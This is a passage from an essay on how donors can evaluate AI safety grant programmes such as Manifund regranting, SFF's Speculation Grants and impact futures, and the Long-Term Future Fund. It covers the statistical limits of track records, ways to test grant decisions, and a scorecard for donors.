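The later money may even come from the same source. BlueDot offers to introduce its seed grant recipients to Coefficient and Longview, and Coefficient is itself a major funder of BlueDot. If Coefficient then supports one of those projects, its decision isn't entirely independent evidence that BlueDot chose well. Regrantors can also increase the follow-on funding their grantees receive by backing organisations that were going to raise money anyway. A donor can correct for some of this by excluding follow-on money from funders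 that share donors or judges with the original funder.

Publications show that a project produced something, but a regrantor can easily accumulate them by funding papers that are nearly finished. Use is better evidence, because people who adopt a tool have to spend time on it. Neither measure suits policy work. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant for changing how Seattle votes. The proposal failed, but a rival proposal that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. The update leaves open whether the new system is an improvement and whether the grant succeeded. One possible sign is how close the city's general elections are, which won't be known until November 2027.

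Grantees know best what happened to their projects, but most of them hope for more money. CEP, which surveys foundations' grantees, told an Israeli education foundation that partners without grants tend to give lower ratings than grantees do (CEP 2020). It compares each foundation's ratings with those of other foundations, and calls a rating higher than typical only if it is above the 65th percentile. The comparison helps because grantees of any foundation have reasons to be polite. AI safety funders could use the same method if several of them agreed on one survey, though they would still need to ask the people they turned down.

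Public reports have gaps too. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Linch Zhang (2024) noted that 13 grantees, who had received $529,819 between them, had asked the LTFF not to publish reports on their grants. The grants he described at length were ones he and his colleagues found interesting. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to follow up the fund's early grants using public information. He mostly didn't contact people, because that would have taken significantly more work. A grantee who had done good work without publicizing it could easily look like a failure in such a review.

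Experts can recognise quality that can't be measured. But they disagree a lot, and in a field this small they are often the funder's friends, colleagues or grantees. A regrantor can also win their approval by funding work they already admire.

Speed is the easiest thing to measure, but the result depends on the starting date. Manifund can pay an urgent grant within a week of the regrantor's recommendation, but that doesn't include the time the project waited for a regrantor to notice it. BlueDot reports an average of five days for its rapid grants and 12 for career grants. A funder can lower this kind of average by quickly rejecting anything complicated. It would be fairer to count from when someone applies until they receive the money or a refusal, and to publish the slowest cases as well as the average.

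A funder can decide quickly and still require a lot of unpaid work from applicants. In one 2026 round, 581 people competed for $1 million. If each spent five hours applying, their time would be worth about $174,000 at the $60 an hour that Becker used for Long's time, or 17% of the money on offer. If the form took 45 minutes, as BlueDot estimates for its seed grants, the total would be about $26,000.

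### Why track records mislead

Most regrantors have made too few grants for anyone to tell how good they are, even with a perfect measure of success. Manifund counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, or about 15 each. Suppose only exceptional outcomes count as successes, and one regrantor's grants succeed 5% of the time and another's 10%. The chance of having no successes in 15 grants is 46% (0.95^15) for the weaker regrantor and 21% (0.9^15) for the better one.

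| Successes in 15 grants | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 21% |
| One | 37% | 34% |
| Two | 13% | 27% |
| Three or more | 4% | 18% |

The better regrantor is twice as good as the other, but would come out ahead only 56% of the time. The two would tie 26% of the time, and the weaker one would come out ahead the other 18%.

Picking the best performer from a larger group is riskier still. If all 22 regrantors had the same 5% success rate and made 15 grants each, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them had three or more successes. That person would look at least four times as good as the average, and a donor might well give them a much bigger budget because of luck.

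A common standard for a reliable comparison is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average is *p*, the number of grants needed from each regrantor is roughly

*n* = (1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For 5% and 10%, this comes to about 435 grants each. A regrantor who made five grants a year would need 87 years.

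The real situation is probably worse. Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen made nearly half of the grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle, so many of the other regrantors have well under 15 grants. Repeat grants to one project, like Becker's to Lyptus Research, aren't separate tests of judgment. Successes also differ enormously in size, so one success like Timaeus can decide a regrantor's reputation.

Track records are more useful for identifying poor regrantors than for ranking good ones. If 80% of one regrantor's projects roughly met their stated goals and only 50% of another's did, about 39 grants each would be enough to tell the two apart. A programme has a longer record than any of its regrantors. If ten of the 201 projects that Manifund's regrantors have backed were exceptional, the programme's underlying rate of exceptional projects would probably be between 3% and 9%. That range is wide, but a donor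 can reasonably judge Manifund on it, whereas one regrantor's record would be too short to judge fairly this way.

### Impact futures

SFF adjusts each Speculator's budget after the next full round, rather than waiting for a long track record. It calls this method impact futures, by analogy with financial contracts that settle at a later price.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the example of an imaginary Speculator called Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it to the Beta Institute. In the next round, the software calculates how much the recommenders value the institute's first $50,000, compared with the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives to anyone. If that best dollar counts as 1 and the institute's first $50,000 averages 0.66 per dollar, Alice's grant is worth $33,000 in "first dollars".

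Tallinn then decides how much budget to return to the Speculators as a group. If he chooses three times the total first-dollar value of their grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000, or $99,000. She now has $249,000 to give away, more than she started with.

Alice's budget depends as much on how Tallinn sets the multiplier as on her grant. If he sets it at three, Alice gains as long as her grant is more than a third as good as the best dollar in the round. If he instead keeps the programme the same size, the multiplier equals the total amount granted divided by its total first-dollar value, and Alice gains only if her grant was better, per dollar, than the Speculators' average.

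This is a clever way to give quick feedback to people who spend someone else's money. SFF has also dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest. If Alice is also a recommender, the software removes her own values when it assesses her grant.

The verdict comes mostly from people reading applications, since few projects will have produced much within a few months. Alice does well if she can predict what the panel will like, and a panel with a blind spot will reward Speculators who share it. The panel and the Speculators also overlap. Five of the nine recommenders SFF named in 2025 were on its public list of Speculators: Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman, Nate Soares, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz. Even if their views of their own grants are excluded, they still judge one another's.

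Speculators also control most of what the recommenders see. If they all overlook a good project, the recommenders will probably never assess it, and no speculator's budget will shrink as a result.

Alice can even get full credit for a grant that changed almost nothing. The formula is based on the value of an organisation's first dollars, so a small grant to a group that the panel was always going to fund scores very well, even though the group would have had the money a few months later. In the 2025 results, 43 of the 82 Speculation Grants were for $40,000 or less. Many of these presumably just got applicants into the round, which is useful to them but is weak evidence of a Speculator's judgment.

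In an early notice, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned that Speculation Grants might not match its S-process grants or its long-term vision, because individuals had chosen them. That independence is a large part of their appeal. Grantors are free to use it, but one who often backs projects that the S-process panel doesn't value will run out of money. SFF could reduce the pressure to choose what the panel values by settling part of each grant two or three years later, using a different panel to judge what the project achieved.

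### Grants that the next panel wouldn't have made

The 2025 results also give some idea of how often the panel disagreed with the Speculators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that $0.59 million of Speculation Grants went beyond what the recommenders later settled on. Seven grantees on its list account for all of it:

| Grantee | Speculation Grant | Recommended | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
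| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| ALLFED | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |
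| Total | $1,858,911 | $1,269,000 | $589,911 |

That leaves nothing for applicants who received a Speculation Grant but no later recommendation, even though their whole grant would be excess. A second check gives the same result. The 82 Speculation Grants on the list add up to $7.67 million, as do SFF's four categories of Speculation Grants for the round ($6.15 million, $0.05 million, $0.88 million and $0.59 million). SFF's total therefore seems to cover only organisations it later recommended.

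It is very likely that there were others. Recommenders had about 120 applications to skim that year. If 95% of those had a Speculation Grant, as in past rounds, that makes 114, of which 82 are on the list. About 30 organisations may have received money from a Speculator and nothing from the panel. SFF's list doesn't show how much they got, but the listed grants suggest a range:

| Assumed size of each missing grant | Total excess | Share of Speculation Grant money |
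|---|---|---|
| None, as in the published figure | $0.59M | 8% |
| $10,000, the smallest on the list | $0.89M | 11% |
| $40,000, the median | $1.79M | 20% |
| $93,600, the mean | $3.40M | 32% |

The median seems a better guess than the mean, because Speculators probably gave their largest grants to organisations they expected the panel to like. SFF also says that it lists most, but not all, of its recommendations, so there could be fewer than 30 missing grants.

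This doesn't mean Tallinn wasted the money, since the panel could have been wrong. But anyone who relied on the published figure would probably overestimate how much the Speculators and the panel agreed, a mistake SFF could prevent by publishing one more number.

### Better ways to find out

A funder can learn much more if it plans the evaluation before it makes the grants. For example, a regrantor could write down four predictions for each grant, such as whether the project will publish its main result within a year and whether it will still be running in two. Fifteen grants would then give the funder 60 predictions to check, instead of one or two successes to judge by.

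Someone else can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores either 0.09 or 0.49, and lower scores are better. Regrantors could cheat by choosing easy questions, which is a reason to have someone else write some of them. Accurate forecasts can show a donor within a year or two whether a regrantor understands the projects they have chosen, but they don't prove that the regrantor can find outstanding ones.

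Blind review takes longer. Several years after a round, reviewers would rate what a mixture of funded and refused projects had achieved, without being told which had been funded. They would recognise some projects anyway, and each project would need several reviewers because they would disagree. They should judge results rather than past decisions. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports a test of an AI reviewer on more than 200 old applications. The AI cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process, and was as good as generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals that the organisation had funded. The organisation treated its own past choices as the best available sign of quality, so an AI that repeated all its mistakes would get a perfect score. Impact futures are circular in the same way.

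Following up with refused applicants is the only direct way to find false negatives. It also shows how many refused applicants got money elsewhere, which helps a funder estimate how many of its own grantees could have done the same. Refusals that had little to do with quality are the most informative. *ACX Grants Results 2025* mentions great ideas that the programme turned down because of complicated conflicts of interest or a lack of money. If those projects did as well without a grant as similar projects did with one, the grants probably made little difference.

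Near misses offer a similar comparison on a larger scale, since applications just above and just below a cut-off should be about equally good. UK AISI may have such a group from its Alignment Project, which shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. The Long-Term Future Fund may have a better one. It raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term projects in general, and it calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of its grants from earlier that year. Applications rated between the old and new standards would have been funded in early 2022 but rejected in 2023. Comparing the two groups would be close to an experiment, although 2023 was also a very different year for AI and its funders.

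Drawing lots among borderline applications, as some science funders do, would remove most of these doubts, because only chance would separate the winners from the losers. The result would apply only to borderline projects, though, not to the funder's favourites. Most AI safety programmes are also too small for such a test. Telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one would take 435 winners and 435 losers, and of the programmes that fund small projects, only BlueDot, with 1,276 grants by November 2026, works on a similar scale.

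### Could the grantmaking.ai round serve as a test?

One recent round has some of the features an evaluation needs. In 2026 a new funding site housed at Manifund gave away $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project, and the reviewers were Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, all of whom are also Manifund regrantors.

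Manifund reports that the round drew 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, an average of $30,303 each. If all 33 had been endorsed, another 58 endorsed applications received nothing. Funding those at the same average would have cost a further $1.76 million, so many of the refusals must have been due to the limited budget.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* promised to make all applications, reviews and funding decisions public, so a researcher could probably identify the 58 and find out what happened to them. This would be much harder at SFF or Coefficient.

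But the two groups probably weren't equally promising to begin with. The reviewers had money for about a third of the projects they endorsed and presumably chose the ones they liked best. The organisers had also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters on the site to give away, so the reviewers may not have picked all 33. A fair comparison would need a ranking that shows which projects narrowly won or lost, and endorsements alone don't provide one.

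The records will also be uneven, because only the 33 winners have to post public updates every quarter. Some of the other 58 may have found money elsewhere, since Lightcone Commons imports applications from the site. That would make the comparison harder to interpret, but knowing how many of them did would suggest how many of the winners could have found another funder.

Even with perfect records, a comparison of groups of 33 and 58 projects could reliably detect only a very large difference. For example, if half of the unfunded projects were still running after a year, almost 80% of the funded ones would have to be running for the difference to be reliably detected. The round has produced a good list of projects to follow up, but it is not a fair test of its reviewers or of the value of its grants.

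A second round could do better at almost no extra cost. With the same 91 endorsements and the same budget, reviewers could fund their 15 favourites outright and draw lots for the other 18 grants among the remaining 76 projects. The organisers hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but they had not announced a second round by 1 November. A year of monthly rounds like this would produce 216 lottery winners and 696 losers, almost enough to tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one.

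### A scorecard for donors

Until somebody runs such a test, a donor can at least ask every programme the same questions. The answers here are for Manifund's regranting programme, which publishes more than most.

| Question | A good answer | Manifund's regranting |
|---|---|---|
| What became of the projects? | An outcome for every grant, including failures | Its later reviews describe results for 6 of 54 projects from 2023 |
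| Would they have found money anyway? | An estimate before each grant, checked later | Regrantors sometimes discuss it; no figure on the dashboard |
| Which good projects did it miss? | A follow-up of refused applicants | Proposals are public; in 2023 it also refused two recommended grants for lack of money |
| How much time do applicants spend? | Average hours, including those refused | Often a short post or a conversation; no figure on the dashboard |
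| How long do they wait? | Days from application to money or refusal | Under a week from recommendation, if urgent |
| Do judges explain their choices? | Reasons for every grant | Reasons shown for 94% of the money to the eight largest projects in the 2025 cycle |
| Do they declare conflicts? | A count, and what happened next | At least three declared in the 2025 cycle, on grants worth about $79,000 |
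| How much money was lost? | The total for projects that stopped or produced nothing | No total; a staff review named three poorly suited grants worth $550,000 |
| Who checked? | Someone outside the programme | Mostly Manifund itself; its main donor reviewed the first few months |

Adding these up into a single score would be a mistake, because a programme could earn points for quick replies and careful disclosures while funding nothing of value. A high count of declared conflicts can mean that a programme's judges are honest or that they mostly fund their friends. Manifund's reviewer thought the $550,000 in grants was a poor fit for regranting, not that the grants had failed, so the figure isn't a measure of loss.

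Manifund does best on the questions about how its regrantors decide and worst on those about what happened to the projects afterwards. Following up all 201 projects would cost about $24,000, assuming two hours on each at $60 an hour. That is less than half a per cent of what the regrantors have given away. Adding an equal number of unfunded proposals would bring the cost to about $48,000.
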